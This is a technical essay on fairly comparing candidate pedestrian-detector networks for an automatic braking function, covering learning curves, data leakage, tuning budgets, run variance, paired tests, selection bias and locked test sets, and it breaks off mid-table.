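Changing to the newer design helped far more than increasing its size. The consortium named the large version the best for dents, apparently because of its precision. But the large version missed about 64 dents and the small one about 48, so the small version would be better for an inspector who relies on the system to find damage. One would expect lower recall from a network too large for its training data, although a difference of 16 dents might not recur in another training run.

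The lightning-strike results come from six images with 13 strikes, which is too little data to rank the networks. The small YOLOv8 had a precision of 98.9%, which the consortium counted as reaching the target, but it found only five of the 13 strikes.

### Learning curves

Rules of thumb for the amount of data differ so much that a team could use them to justify almost any decision. The MLEAP Consortium lists three. One sets the number of examples per class at 20, 200 or 2,000, depending on the model and the target. Another requires more examples than input values, for instance 20% more, which comes to about 1.5 million for colour images of 640 × 640 pixels. The third requires a fixed number of examples per weight, for instance ten, which comes to 75 million for YOLOv5s.

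The consortium also recommends learning curves, which plot performance against the amount of training data. The team can draw one for each candidate as follows:

1. Select 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the training journeys, so that each selection contains the previous one and has a similar mix of day and night.
2. Train every candidate on each selection, adjusting the length of training and other settings to the amount of data.
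3. Measure all the models on the same validation set and at the same rate of false positives.
4. Repeat the training with other selections, especially at 10%, where chance has the greatest effect.

If training time grows in proportion to the data, training once on each of the four selections takes 1.85 times as long as one full training run. Doing this three times for each of three candidates therefore takes about as long as 17 full runs.

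The invented results below give the share of pedestrians missed in single images, with the threshold set to allow 0.001 false positives per image. They cannot be compared with the 2% limit, which applies to whole encounters. The results include a second version of A, trained from scratch, to show the effect of A's pre-training.

| Training journeys | A | A from scratch | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
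| 10% | 6.4% | 27.9% | 9.2% | 7.9% |
| 25% | 4.6% | 15.1% | 5.7% | 5.6% |
| 50% | 3.6% | 9.5% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 100% | 2.8% | 6.0% | 2.8% | 3.3% |

The curves for B and C cross at a little over 25% of the data. A team that compared candidates on a tenth of its video to save time would have preferred C, although B does better on the full set. At 100%, A and B are level, but B is improving faster. If both trends continued, doubling the data again would bring B to about 2.0% and A to about 2.2%. This difference matters little for a choice the team must make now, but it could matter if the carmaker plans to retrain the detector every year with new recordings.

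The consortium quotes a formula for extending such curves, y = 100 + b₁x^(b₂), where y is the accuracy in percent and x is the amount of training data. Both constants are negative for a model that improves with data, so the formula predicts that accuracy will approach 100%. Real curves often level off below 100% because some labels are wrong or some pedestrians are too small to recognise. Adding a constant for this remaining error is safer, but four points are too few to estimate it well. It is reasonable to extrapolate to twice the data, but an estimate for a hundred times as much would be little more than a guess.

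Errors on the training data help explain a disappointing curve. If a candidate makes many errors on both training and validation images, the cause is probably bias, and a larger network or longer training may help. If it makes few errors in training but many in validation, variance is the more likely cause, and more data or a simpler network may help. The consortium's advice is to "go from simple to complex", which for the team means starting with C and moving to a larger candidate only if the measurements justify it.

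The team should also draw separate curves for important groups, because the overall curve would not show differences between them. For example, B might overtake C on adults in daylight at 25% of the data and still be behind on children at night at 100%, because the video contains so few children at night.

### Conditions missing from the data

A learning curve predicts how performance will change with more data of the same kind, but not how a network will perform in conditions that nobody recorded. If the video contains no snow, neither the validation set nor a locked test set from the same recordings can show which candidate would miss a pedestrian in falling snow.

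The MLEAP Consortium met this problem in two of its three functions. The lightning-strike images did not cover all the lighting conditions, paint colours and camera angles in which the system was meant to work. Airbus had trained its speech model only on recordings from French airports, and the model was less robust when the consortium tested it on a wider range of accents. Changing the architecture would not have filled these gaps in the data.

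Augmentation can fill some gaps. Darkening daytime images may help a little at dusk, but it does not add headlight glare or reflective clothing. In the consortium's inspection tests, augmentation increased the variety of the lightning-strike images but did not improve the results as much as expected. It may also have made the dent images less representative.

Changing what the camera records can improve detection more than using a larger network. The YOLOv5 dent detector reached an average precision of 69% on dents lit by an LED lamp and 55% on the others, because the beam changes shape where it falls on a dent. A carmaker has fewer options than an inspector, who can bring a lamp to every aircraft, but better headlights or an infrared camera might still improve detection at night more than a larger network would.

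To find the gaps, the team can divide the operational design domain into combinations of conditions and count the distinct pedestrians in each. Three levels of light, three kinds of weather, two kinds of road and three groups of people give 54 combinations, and some will probably be empty. The team cannot record more video before the choice. It can exclude an empty combination from the operational design domain, but only if the car can recognise those conditions and the driver knows that the function is unavailable. A combination such as children on dark country roads is harder to exclude, because the car cannot detect in advance that a child is there. If that combination is empty, the carmaker has to obtain the missing data before release or restrict the function on all dark country roads. Candidate A's backbone may have learned from pictures of children at night, but without such pedestrians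 in the validation set the team has no evidence that this helps.

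## Comparing candidates fairly on the same data

Once the team knows what its video covers, it can train A, B and C and compare them on the validation set. If B misses fewer pedestrians than C, the reason may be B's architecture, but it may also be a better training recipe, more careful tuning, richer pre-training data or a lucky random start. The team has to keep these other factors equal where possible and measure the effect of any that still differ.

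### Splitting by drive, site or patient

Picking 20% of the images at random for the validation set is quick, but it makes the comparison unreliable when the images come from video. If a pedestrian appears in 40 images, the chance that all 40 end up in the training set is 0.8⁴⁰, or about 1 in 7,500. Nearly every such pedestrian would therefore appear in both sets, often in images taken a tenth of a second apart. This overlap, known as leakage, inflates every candidate's score. It probably inflates the score of a large network such as A most, because A can memorise more individual coats and street corners, so leakage can also change the ranking.

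With real video, the team should keep whole drives on one side of the split, not just individual video sequences as SMIRK's developers did, because the weather, the light and sometimes the same people recur throughout a drive. If the recording car followed the same route every morning, the team should split by route or by town instead.

Teams should split data into training and test sets by whatever will be new when the product is in use. Railway signals stand in fixed places, so a rail team should keep all recordings of one stretch of line in the same set. Otherwise the network could learn to recognise the place instead of the signal. A medical team should keep all scans of one patient in the same set. If it plans to sell to hospitals that supplied no data, it should also keep all data from some hospitals for testing, since other scanners may produce different images.

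For safety-related applications, EASA expects the test set to have "no common data point" with the training and validation data. A random split of video frames could satisfy this wording even if it put neighbouring frames in different sets, because they are different data points. But EASA lets applicants set their own independence requirements and expects stricter ones for more critical uses, so the team can require that the test set share no drive with the training and validation data.

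There are far fewer drives than images, so randomly splitting the data by drive could put nearly all the night driving on one side. The team should check that both sides of the split contain darkness, rain and children, and then use the same split for every candidate.

### Recipes that pass for architectures

In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) retrained ResNet-50 to see how much of the apparent progress in architectures was progress in training. ResNet-50 is a convolutional network from 2015 with 50 layers and about 26 million weights. They kept its structure and changed only the training recipe, using a longer schedule, a different loss and stronger augmentation, including images blended from two photographs. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet, a benchmark of photographs in 1,000 classes.

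| Recipe for ResNet-50 | Epochs | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 90 | 75.3% |
| Default of the PyTorch software library | 90 | 76.1% |
| New, short | 100 | 78.1% |
| New, medium | 300 | 79.8% |
| New, long | 600 | 80.4% |

The gain of about five points is larger than many differences between architectures. When Wightman and colleagues trained both networks with the long recipe, ResNet-152, which has three times as many layers as ResNet-50, scored 82.0% and ResNet-50 scored 80.4%. ResNet-152 had scored 78.3% with the older library recipe, so comparing that figure with ResNet-50's new score would wrongly suggest that the smaller network was better.

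Giving every candidate the same recipe does not solve the problem, because a recipe can suit one architecture better than another. Wightman and colleagues put considerable effort into separate 300-epoch recipes for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a transformer of about the same size, and then swapped them:

| | ResNet-50 | DeiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe developed for ResNet-50 | 79.9% | 79.6% |
| Recipe developed for DeiT-S | 79.2% | 80.4% |

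Each network beats the other when both are trained with the recipe developed for it. The fairest comparison in the table is between 79.9% and 80.4%, the scores the two networks get when each uses its own recipe. On a second set of test images, DeiT-S led with both recipes, so ResNet-50's narrow win with its own recipe also depended on which images the researchers used.

These image classifiers date from 2021, and pre-training has since become a larger part of building such models. *A Holistic Assessment of the Reliability of Machine Learning Systems* (Corso, Karamadian and colleagues, 2023) cites a finding that, among architectures developed after 2014, better ImageNet scores no longer went with better results on real-world datasets. Gains on those datasets came largely from pre-training on more data. The improvement Robinson and colleagues got in 2025 by switching to the DINOv2 backbone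 fits this pattern.

The learning curves suggest that A owes much of its performance to pre-training. To see whether its architecture adds anything, the team can start all three candidates from backbones pre-trained on the same images, if such weights exist. It should also compare the candidates using the best pre-training available for each, because the carmaker would install those versions. If no matching weights exist, the team can still choose A, but it should credit the result to the candidate as a whole rather than to the transformer.

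### Equal tuning budgets

Tuning means trying different settings, such as the learning rate, which controls how far the weights move at each training step. Engineers who know C well may try 40 settings for it and three for A, then credit C's architecture with an advantage that came from their own experience. The team should decide beforehand how much tuning each candidate gets, for instance 20 trials. Each search should start from that candidate's published training recipe and follow the same automatic procedure.

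The budget can count trials or computing time. If one run of A takes four times as long as one run of C, 20 trials of C take as long as five of A. Giving each architecture the same number of trials is fairer to the architectures, but an equal time limit better matches the team's resources. The team should choose which measure to hold equal before it starts, and report both measures.

One objection to equal tuning budgets is that they favour architectures that are easy to tune. A might need 60 trials to reach its best performance but then outperform C for the life of the car. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, answer this by treating tuning as part of the procedure being compared, so that the resources it uses and its failures count. This makes sense for a carmaker that retrains its detector every year, because a candidate that needs 60 trials will often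 not get them.

The reply is weaker if the carmaker tunes once and installs the result in a million cars, because the computing time matters little compared with the harm from missed pedestrians. The team can check whether the objection applies by plotting each candidate's best validation result against the number of trials. If A is still improving after 20 trials, the team should extend the search for all three. More trials also mean more chances of a lucky score (see the next section).

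### How much results vary between runs

Even with a fixed recipe, two training runs give different results. In *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) measured how much each source of variation, such as the starting weights or the order of the training examples, contributes. For each one, they ran 200 trainings and kept everything else fixed. They studied five tasks: image classification, image segmentation (assigning every pixel to a class), two language tasks and predicting how protein fragments bind.

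The choice of data caused the most variation, measured by repeatedly drawing new training sets from the available examples and testing on the rest. Starting weights usually contributed less than half as much variance, although many researchers vary nothing else when they repeat a run. Repeating the search for the best settings had about as much effect as changing the starting weights. The total variation was of the same order as the improvements researchers typically publish.

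Bouthillier and colleagues then simulated comparisons between pairs of algorithms. A comparison of single runs declared a winner about 10% of the time when there was no real difference, and overlooked about 75% of the differences that mattered. They recommend three changes:

- Vary as many sources as possible between runs, including the starting weights, the data order and the augmentation.
- Use several random splits of the data instead of one.
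- Prefer one algorithm only if the difference is statistically significant and large enough to matter.

For the last of these, they count how often one algorithm beats the other over paired runs, in which both use the same split. A difference matters, in their view, if the better algorithm would win at least 75% of the time. This rule cut the share of overlooked differences to about 30%, with about 5% false alarms. The number of paired runs needed to detect a winning probability γ, with error rates of 5% in both directions, is:

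N ≥ {3.29 / [√6 × (γ − 0.5)]}²

For γ = 0.75 this gives 29 runs per candidate, or 87 for A, B and C together. That is about five times the computing needed for the learning curves in the previous section, and more than most detector teams have available. If a candidate wins 90% of the time, it needs only 12 runs. Tuning each candidate once and varying everything else afterwards also greatly reduces the computing needed. In one of the experiments, it cut the computing time for 100 runs from 1,070 hours to 21, but made the results somewhat less reliable.

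Later studies have examined parts of the experiment without repeating all of it. Eve and colleagues, who include one of the 2021 authors, tested the advice to use several splits. On medical images and language tasks, they found that 20 splits could make a score as precise as a single split with about 11 times as much test data, whereas a common approximation suggests there is little to gain beyond five splits when 20% of the data is held out each time. The experiments in *Reshuffling Resampling Splits Can Improve Generalization of Hyperparameter Optimization* (2024) follow the same advice, with a new test sample for every repetition.

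Other work has focused on random seeds, which fix the starting weights and the order of the data. Huang (2026), in *Can Training Logs Make Model Comparisons More Precise?*, trained three image classifiers 50 times each on three datasets. The standard deviation between runs was between 0.13 and 0.69 percentage points. All nine differences between architectures were at least one point, and the widest 95% interval was ±0.23 points, so seeds alone could not explain the differences. But Huang used one data split and different training recipes for the architectures, so the results don't show that the architecture caused the differences or that the ranking would hold on new images. Huang also tried to narrow the intervals with information from early in training, but with only ten runs per model, this made them wider in every comparison.

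A candidate with a better average may also be less consistent. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) reports 28 experiments on image classifiers, with 100 seeds each, that found no relation between a model's average accuracy and its spread. Larger models were not reliably more consistent than smaller ones either. The paper also cites earlier research in which details such as rounding and parallel processing changed overall accuracy by up to 2.9% and accuracy on individual classes by up to 52.4%. The team should therefore report the spread for children and for night driving separately, even if the overall miss rate hardly changes.

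The invented figures below show why the mean is not enough. For each of five runs, the team drew a new split of the drives and a new seed, then trained both B and C on that split. Each figure is the share of pedestrians missed in single images, at 0.001 false positives per image.

| Run | B | C |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.2% | 3.1% |
| 2 | 2.9% | 3.3% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 2.5% | 3.3% |
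| Mean | 2.8% | 3.3% |
| Standard deviation | 0.7 points | 0.2 points |

B is better on average but also has the worst single run. A 95% interval for the average difference, calculated from the five pairs, is about −0.1 to 1.1 points. Even this is too narrow, because the five training sets overlap. The team should investigate run 4 before choosing B, since next year's retraining could produce a similar model. The table would also help with EASA's objective LM-11, which calls for an analysis of the learning algorithm's stability when the training data, starting weights or tuning change.

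### A paired test on the same pedestrians

Repeated runs compare two ways of producing a detector, but the car will contain only one trained model. To compare two particular models, the team can test them on the same pedestrians and look at the cases where their results differ.

Suppose the validation drives contain 2,000 pedestrians, and the team selects one image of each from 40 m away. B's model misses 40 of these pedestrians and C's misses 52. Each miss applies only to that image, so the model may still have detected the person in other images from the same encounter.

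| | C finds the person | C misses the person |
|---|---|---|
| B finds the person | 1,934 | 26 |
| B misses the person | 14 | 26 |

B's miss rate is 2.0% against 2.6% for C, which is 23% lower. The people whom both models find or both miss say nothing about which is better. That leaves 40 people, 14 missed only by B and 26 only by C. If the models were equally good, each of these 40 would be like the toss of a fair coin. McNemar's test measures how unusual the result would then be:

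χ² = (|26 − 14| − 1)² / (26 + 14) = 121/40 ≈ 3.0

This gives a p-value of about 0.08, as does an exact binomial test. Two equally good models would differ at least this much about once in 12 comparisons, so B's lower miss rate may be chance. A 95% interval for the difference runs from roughly zero to 1.2 percentage points.

Pairing makes the test considerably more sensitive. If the team treated the two miss rates as coming from separate groups of 2,000 people, p would be about 0.2. The usual cut-off of 0.05 still calls for some caution, because a split of 13 to 27 would have given p of about 0.04, and it would be unwise to choose a detector based on the result for one pedestrian.

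### Resampling whole drives

McNemar's test assumes that the 2,000 results are independent. Counting every video frame as a separate result would violate this assumption. If each person appeared in 40 frames and each model either found or missed them in all 40, the counts of 14 and 26 would become 560 and 1,040. The p-value would fall far below one in a billion, even though the team had observed no additional pedestrians.

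Using one image per person removes most of this error, but people on the same drive still share its light, weather and streets. Bouthillier and colleagues point out that correlated errors make a measured score vary more than the formula for independent errors predicts. With m people per drive and a correlation of ρ between their results, the variance grows by a factor of about 1 + (m − 1)ρ. If the 2,000 people come from 50 drives with 40 people each, even a correlation of 0.05 nearly triples the variance. The sample then gives about as much information as 680 independent pedestrians, and the p-value rises to about 0.3.

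The team does not have to guess the correlation. It can estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole drives:

1. For each drive, count the pedestrians, those whom only B misses and those whom only C misses.
2. Draw 50 drives at random from the 50, putting each one back after drawing it, so that some occur twice and others not at all.
3. Calculate the difference between the two miss rates on the drives drawn.
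4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

Suppose that on one drive into a low sun, C alone missed nine people and B alone missed one, and that the other 30 disagreements occurred on 30 different drives. Two-thirds of B's lead of 12 people then comes from a single drive, which about 36% of the resamples will omit. The 95% interval becomes roughly −0.2 to 1.7 points, which is wider than before and clearly includes zero. With only a handful of drives, this interval would also be unreliable, because resampling cannot add conditions that those drives lacked.

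### When candidates tie

Bouthillier and colleagues advise researchers to highlight the best algorithm and every other one that is statistically indistinguishable from it. The team would therefore treat B and C as tied on misses and choose between them on other criteria, such as calibration, speed and which pedestrians each one misses. If B has no advantage on those criteria, C's small size is a good reason to choose it.

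This tie does not prove that the models are equally safe, because the interval is still consistent with C missing 1.7 more people in every hundred. Before the comparison, the team should write down the largest difference it is willing to ignore, say 0.5 points. If the whole interval lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the candidates are equivalent for practical purposes. Here the interval extends well beyond that range, so the team has too little evidence to rank them.

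The team can get more evidence without recording new video by returning to k-fold sampling. If the 50 validation drives are a fifth of those available for development, holding out each fifth in turn gives 10,000 pedestrians to evaluate on instead of 2,000, without using the locked test set. Each candidate must be trained five times, and the result applies to the candidate architecture rather than to any one trained model.

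With three candidates there are three pairs to compare, which makes it more likely that at least one difference will appear significant by chance. A simple correction is to divide the cut-off by three and require p below about 0.017. The tests may also show that A is clearly better than C but find no clear difference between B and either of them. In that case, the team should carry A and B forward as equals on misses, and keep C only if it meets every limit and has another advantage that could justify the extra misses.

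## Why the best score overstates the chosen model

When a team compares candidates on a validation set, the winner's miss rate there is usually lower than the miss rate to expect on the road. A candidate can come first because it is better than the others, or because the validation set happens to contain few of the pedestrians it misses. Luck is likely to matter more as the team tries more candidates. The resulting gap between the winner's score and its true performance is called selection bias.

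### Twenty equal candidates

Suppose the team trains C with 20 different tuning settings, and all 20 versions have a true miss rate of 2.3%. Every one of them fails the 2% limit on missed encounters. The team scores each version on the same 2,000 validation encounters, each with a different pedestrian. The standard error, which measures how far one score typically strays from the true rate p, is:

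σ = √[p(1 − p)/n] = √(0.023 × 0.977/2,000) ≈ 0.34 percentage points

If the versions' errors are independent, the lowest of 20 scores lies on average 1.87 standard errors below the true rate. The best version should therefore score about 1.7% and appear to pass. The chance that at least one of the 20 versions scores 2% or less is 99%, compared with 21% for a single version.

In practice the errors are not independent, because a person in dark clothes behind a parked van is hard for every version to detect. In the paired comparison of B and C in the previous section, the correlation between their errors was about 0.56. Shared errors raise or lower all the scores together, so they don't help one version overtake another. If every pair of versions has a correlation of ρ, the expected best score is:

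best ≈ p − c × σ × √(1 − ρ)

Here c is the average lead of the winner in standard errors, which grows slowly with the number of candidates:

| Candidates tried | c | Best score, independent errors | Best score, correlation 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 2.0% | 2.1% |
| 20 | 1.87 | 1.7% | 1.9% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.5% | 1.7% |

With a correlation of 0.5, at least one of the 20 versions still appears to pass about three times in four. If the team then tests the winner on new encounters, the expected result is 2.3% again, because the luck that put it first does not carry over.

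Picking the winner is still sensible. Suppose the true miss rates of the 20 versions varied around 2.3% with a standard deviation of σ, and their errors were independent. The winner would then score about 1.4% on average and have a true rate of about 1.9%, so half of its apparent lead would be real. The team would still be wrong to use 1.4% in the safety argument.

Engineers often undercount the candidates. The true number includes every random seed, confidence threshold and abandoned experiment that someone scored on the validation set before deciding what to keep.

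### Nested cross-validation

One remedy is to repeat the whole selection several times, each time on data that leaves out some drives, and to score each winner on the drives it has never met. This is nested cross-validation:

1. Divide the development drives into five outer groups and set one aside.
2. Divide the remaining drives into five inner groups, and use these to compare all the candidates and settings.
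3. Train the winner on all the remaining drives and score it on the outer group set aside in step 1.
4. Repeat with each of the other outer groups set aside in turn, and average the five scores.

Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, measured the effect of omitting the inner loop on 13 small datasets, using kernel ridge regression, a simpler method than a neural network. On every dataset, the error rate was lower when they chose the settings once on all the data and then cross-validated than when they chose the settings afresh in each fold. The difference was below 0.35 percentage points on 11 datasets but reached 1.2 points on breast cancer data, where the error rate was 26.3% with settings chosen once and 27.5% with settings chosen in each fold.

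A shortcut in choosing settings can also distort the ranking of methods. Cawley and Talbot found almost no difference between three classifiers when they chose the settings afresh for every split of the data. When they used a popular shortcut for kernel ridge regression alone, taking the median of the settings chosen on the first five splits, that method appeared significantly better than the other two. Even when they applied the shortcut to every method, it inflated the apparent performance of kernel ridge regression significantly more than that of one of the other classifiers on five of the 13 datasets. Giving A, B and C the same biased test would therefore not guarantee a fair comparison.

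Too much tuning can make the chosen model itself worse. In a simulation with only 64 examples per dataset, Cawley and Talbot kept adjusting the settings to reduce the cross-validation error. After 30 to 40 steps, that error was still falling, but the true error had begun to rise. The size of this effect will not carry over to a modern detector trained on far more data, but any selection based on a noisy score has the same risk.

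Nested cross-validation takes a lot of compute for deep networks. With 20 settings for each of three architectures, five outer groups and five inner groups, the team would need about 1,500 training runs. Using a single inner split reduces this to about 300. As with k-fold sampling, the result describes a procedure rather than the particular model that goes into the car, because the winner may differ between outer groups.

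### Correcting for the number of candidates

A cheaper remedy is to keep the validation score and widen its margin of error. If the winner of k candidates has a score of s on n independent encounters, an approximate upper limit on its true miss rate is:

U = s + z × √[s(1 − s)/n]

For one candidate at 95% confidence, z is 1.645. For k candidates, the team divides the permitted 5% error by k and looks up the matching z, which is 2.81 for 20 candidates.

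Suppose the best of 20 versions misses 28 of the 2,000 pedestrians, or 1.4%. The upper limit is 1.8% without the correction, so the version seems to meet the 2% requirement, but the correction raises the limit to 2.1%, and the team can no longer claim that it does. An exact binomial calculation, which is better when misses are few, gives limits of 1.9% without the correction and 2.3% with it, and leads to the same decision.

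The correction grows slowly with the number of candidates, and z is only 4.06 for 2,000 of them. It is also stricter than necessary when the candidates make similar errors. But the team must fix the list of candidates before seeing any scores. In most searches, the results of the first ten trials determine the settings of the eleventh, so a count of 20 does not cover every version the search could have reached. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) explains that the model and the test set stop being independent once feedback from the test influences the choice of model. The usual formulas then no longer apply directly, even if the developers have never seen a test image.

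### Keeping the test set locked

A locked test set avoids the problem of counting candidates, because the team runs only the chosen model on it. The test set loses this advantage if the team changes the model in response to the result. For example, if the chosen model misses too many people at night, and the team adds darker training images, retrains and passes on the second attempt, the team has used the test set to choose between two models. EASA warns that going back to the data or the training settings after a test may invalidate the test set, in which case the applicant needs a new, independent one.

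EASA expects applicants to run the same test set on both the trained model and the converted inference model. This does no harm if the second run only checks that the conversion worked. But if engineers try several conversions and keep the one with the best test score, that score is biased upward.

The York method, set out in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021), is stricter about what developers may know. It separates the data into development data, internal test data and verification data. Developers work with the first two. The model is tested on the verification data only when the developers consider it fit for release, and information about those data stays hidden from them. Otherwise, a developer who learned that the model had missed a particular cyclist in fog could add that image to the training set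 and obtain a model that finds this cyclist but is no better in fog generally.

Hawkins and colleagues also want the people who collect verification data to look for realistic ways to break the model. Their example is a car using high beams in fog and rain on an icy road while another vehicle approaches on the wrong side. Such cases help expose weaknesses, but the miss rate on them is a poor estimate of the miss rate in ordinary driving. The team therefore needs hard cases to look for failures and a representative sample of drives to estimate how often they occur.

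A failed test is a serious problem because the team cannot record more video. The team could divide its locked drives into two sealed parts and keep the second for one further attempt. Each part would then give a less precise result, and the carmaker would still need new recordings if the second attempt failed.

The colleague who keeps the test set should also agree beforehand how much to report. A list of missed pedestrians helps developers far more than a pass or fail, but it also makes the test set less independent. Blum and Hardt's *The Ladder* (2015) proposes limiting feedback in competitions by updating the leaderboard only when a new entry beats the previous best by a clear margin. When Blum and Hardt applied this scheme to 1,785 entries in a Kaggle photo-quality contest, the rankings hardly changed. *Reducing overfitting in challenge-based competitions* (2016) later described a weakness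 in the scheme that permits severe overfitting when the sample is small. A team with a few hundred night-time encounters should therefore not rely on it to make repeated testing safe.

### How much data the final check needs

The smallest useful test is one in which the detector misses nobody. If the true miss rate is p, the chance of no misses in n independent encounters is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

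(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

To show that the miss rate is below 2%, the team needs about 150 encounters without a miss. To show that it is below the 0.7% limit for night driving, the team needs about 430. If the test contains only 30 wheelchair users and the detector finds all of them, the true miss rate for wheelchair users could still be about 10%.

A test with no room for misses will reject many good detectors. A detector that truly misses 1% of pedestrians has only a 22% chance of getting through 150 encounters without a miss. A larger test can allow some misses and still show that the rate is below 2%:

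| Misses allowed | Encounters needed for the 2% limit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 150 |
| 1 | 240 |
| 5 | 530 |
| 17 | 1,275 |

With 1,275 encounters and at most 17 misses, the detector with a true rate of 1% passes about 90% of the time.

The flawed version of C, with a true miss rate of 2.3%, has about a one in five chance of missing 40 or fewer encounters in a fresh set of 2,000, so comparing the measured rate with the 2% limit is too lenient. To show with 95% confidence that the true rate is below the limit, the team can accept at most 29 misses. The flawed version would then pass only about once in 200 attempts, while a detector with a true miss rate of 1% would still pass about 98% of the time.

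These sizes assume independent encounters. With 40 pedestrians per drive and a correlation of 0.05 between their results, the variance nearly triples, as in the previous section. The test that needed 1,275 encounters would then need about 3,800, or roughly 94 drives. A carmaker with only 50 recorded test drives should work this out before choosing a model, while it can still plan more recordings for the release decision.

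For rarer failures, direct testing becomes impossible. Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023), in *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, consider obstacle detection for driverless freight trains, with a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour. By the rule of three, demonstrating this directly would take 30 million failure-free hours, about 3,400 years. They instead estimate an upper limit on each trained network's error probability and calculate how much several independent channels reduce the risk. The final risk figure depends on whether the channels fail independently.

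### What happens when thousands of people reuse a test set

If selection bias is so easy to produce, it should badly affect famous benchmarks, because researchers have compared thousands of models on the same images for years. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues tested this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building new test sets for ImageNet and for CIFAR-10, a benchmark of tiny pictures in ten classes. They took new images from the original sources and followed the original instructions for selecting and labelling them.

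Every model scored lower on the new images, by 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. Yet the order of the models hardly changed. ResNet-152, for example, fell from 78.3% to 67.0% on ImageNet but stayed in 21st place. On average, a model that scored one point higher on the old test set scored 1.1 points higher on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points higher for CIFAR-10.

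Those slopes are evidence against the most serious worry, that years of reported progress were just adaptation to particular test images. If they had been, the newest models, which had the most opportunity to benefit from earlier results, should have gained little on new images, but they gained more on those than on the original ones. Chance variation is also too small to explain the drop. The original ImageNet comparison used 50,000 images, so the standard error at 80% accuracy is about 0.18 points. Even the best of 1,000 equally good models with independent errors would score only about 0.6 points too high.

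Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to slightly harder images. When they kept only the images that most human raters had matched to the right class, accuracy rose to about 2 points above the original level. Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication*, then found that noise in the ratings had distorted the attempt to match the old set's difficulty. After they corrected for this noise, only about 3.6 points of the average 11.7-point drop remained unexplained. The cause resembles selection bias, because an image chosen for its high rating from a few people tends to get a lower one from the next group. Adaptation to the old test set could still explain part of the remainder. Recht and colleagues acknowledge that they could not rule out a form of adaptation that lowers every model's accuracy by a similar amount.

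Results from competitions are similar. Kaggle shows participants a public score on one part of the hidden data and uses another part for the final ranking. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* cites an analysis of more than 100 Kaggle competitions that found little evidence of severe overfitting, and *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) calls this result surprising given how many teams reuse the same scores. There are exceptions, such as a particle-physics contest with almost 2,000 participants described in *Machine Learning scientific competitions and datasets* (2020). One team adjusted its parameters semi-automatically to raise its public score, and it led the public table but finished eighth in the final ranking. *MLE-bench* (2024), a test of AI agents on Kaggle tasks, uses only the final rankings because public scores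 are sometimes overfitted.

A small in-house validation set is still unsafe to reuse. A lucky gain of 0.6 points is small next to the 20% error rate of a good ImageNet model from 2019, but it is more than a quarter of a 2.3% miss rate. The stable ImageNet ranking also covered models with accuracies from 21% to 83%. Among the leaders, only tenths of a point apart, the first fell to third and the fourth rose to first. Candidates A, B and C are about as close together as those leaders.

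The team also needs more than a ranking, because the brake has to meet an absolute limit. A detector that still ranks first is unacceptable if its miss rate doubles on new roads. Someone choosing a network for a photo app, by contrast, may not mind that every score is 11 points too high, as long as the best network is still the best.

The newest work, *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?*, points out that when a benchmark has several rankings, many more entries can rank first in at least one of them. A safety team faces the same problem when it reports misses separately for children, night and rain. Those separate scores are necessary, but each gives the developers another way to select a lucky result, which makes an untouched final test more valuable.

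### Automated architecture search

In neural architecture search, a program proposes and scores hundreds or thousands of architectures and returns the best one. With selection on this scale, the winner's score during the search is a poor guide to what the search has achieved.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, compared eight search methods on five image datasets. For each method, they trained eight architectures that the search had found and eight drawn at random from the same set of possible architectures, all with the same recipe. They measured the relative improvement:

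RI = 100 × (accuracy after search − accuracy of random architectures)/accuracy of random architectures

The results ranged from −3.4% to 2.9%. In 13 of the 40 comparisons, the search did worse than random choice, and only one method beat random choice on all five datasets.

One reason was that the possible architectures differed very little in accuracy. Yang and colleagues trained 214 random architectures from a popular search space on CIFAR-10, and all of them scored between 96.2% and 97.6%, with a standard deviation of 0.23 points. With 10,000 test images, the standard error of a single score near 97% is about 0.17 points, so much of that spread could be chance. When they retrained 32 architectures with another random seed, the agreement between the two rankings (Kendall's tau) was 0.48, so about a quarter of all pairs changed order. Changing the training recipe moved accuracy by more than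 three points, while the largest gain from a search on this dataset was 0.69.

These methods date from 2018 and 2019, and newer searches often cover choices with larger effects. In RF-DETR, engineers can vary settings such as image resolution without retraining. These settings change the running time considerably, so a search can find a faster detector even if the differences in accuracy are small.

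When candidate networks share most of their weights, a search can easily score thousands of them on the same small validation set. Suppose 5,000 configurations all have a true miss rate of 2.3%, and the shared weights give their errors a correlation of 0.9. The best one would still appear, by chance, to miss only about 1.9% of 2,000 pedestrians. The team can guard against this by limiting the search to the validation drives, comparing the winner with several randomly chosen configurations that are equally fast, and testing only the final choice on the locked drives.

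## Measuring the errors that cause harm

A locked test set gives an unbiased estimate of the chosen metric, but that is little help if the metric counts the wrong errors. Average precision gives a pedestrian stepping off the kerb 10 m ahead the same weight as one waiting at a bus stop 80 m away. It can therefore rank two detectors in the wrong order for a function that has to prevent collisions.

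### Near and far pedestrians

Suppose a validation set contains 200 near pedestrians, within the 30 m by which the car needs a confirmed detection, and 800 far ones. Detector P finds 92% of the 1,000 people and detector Q finds 90%:

| | P misses | Q misses |
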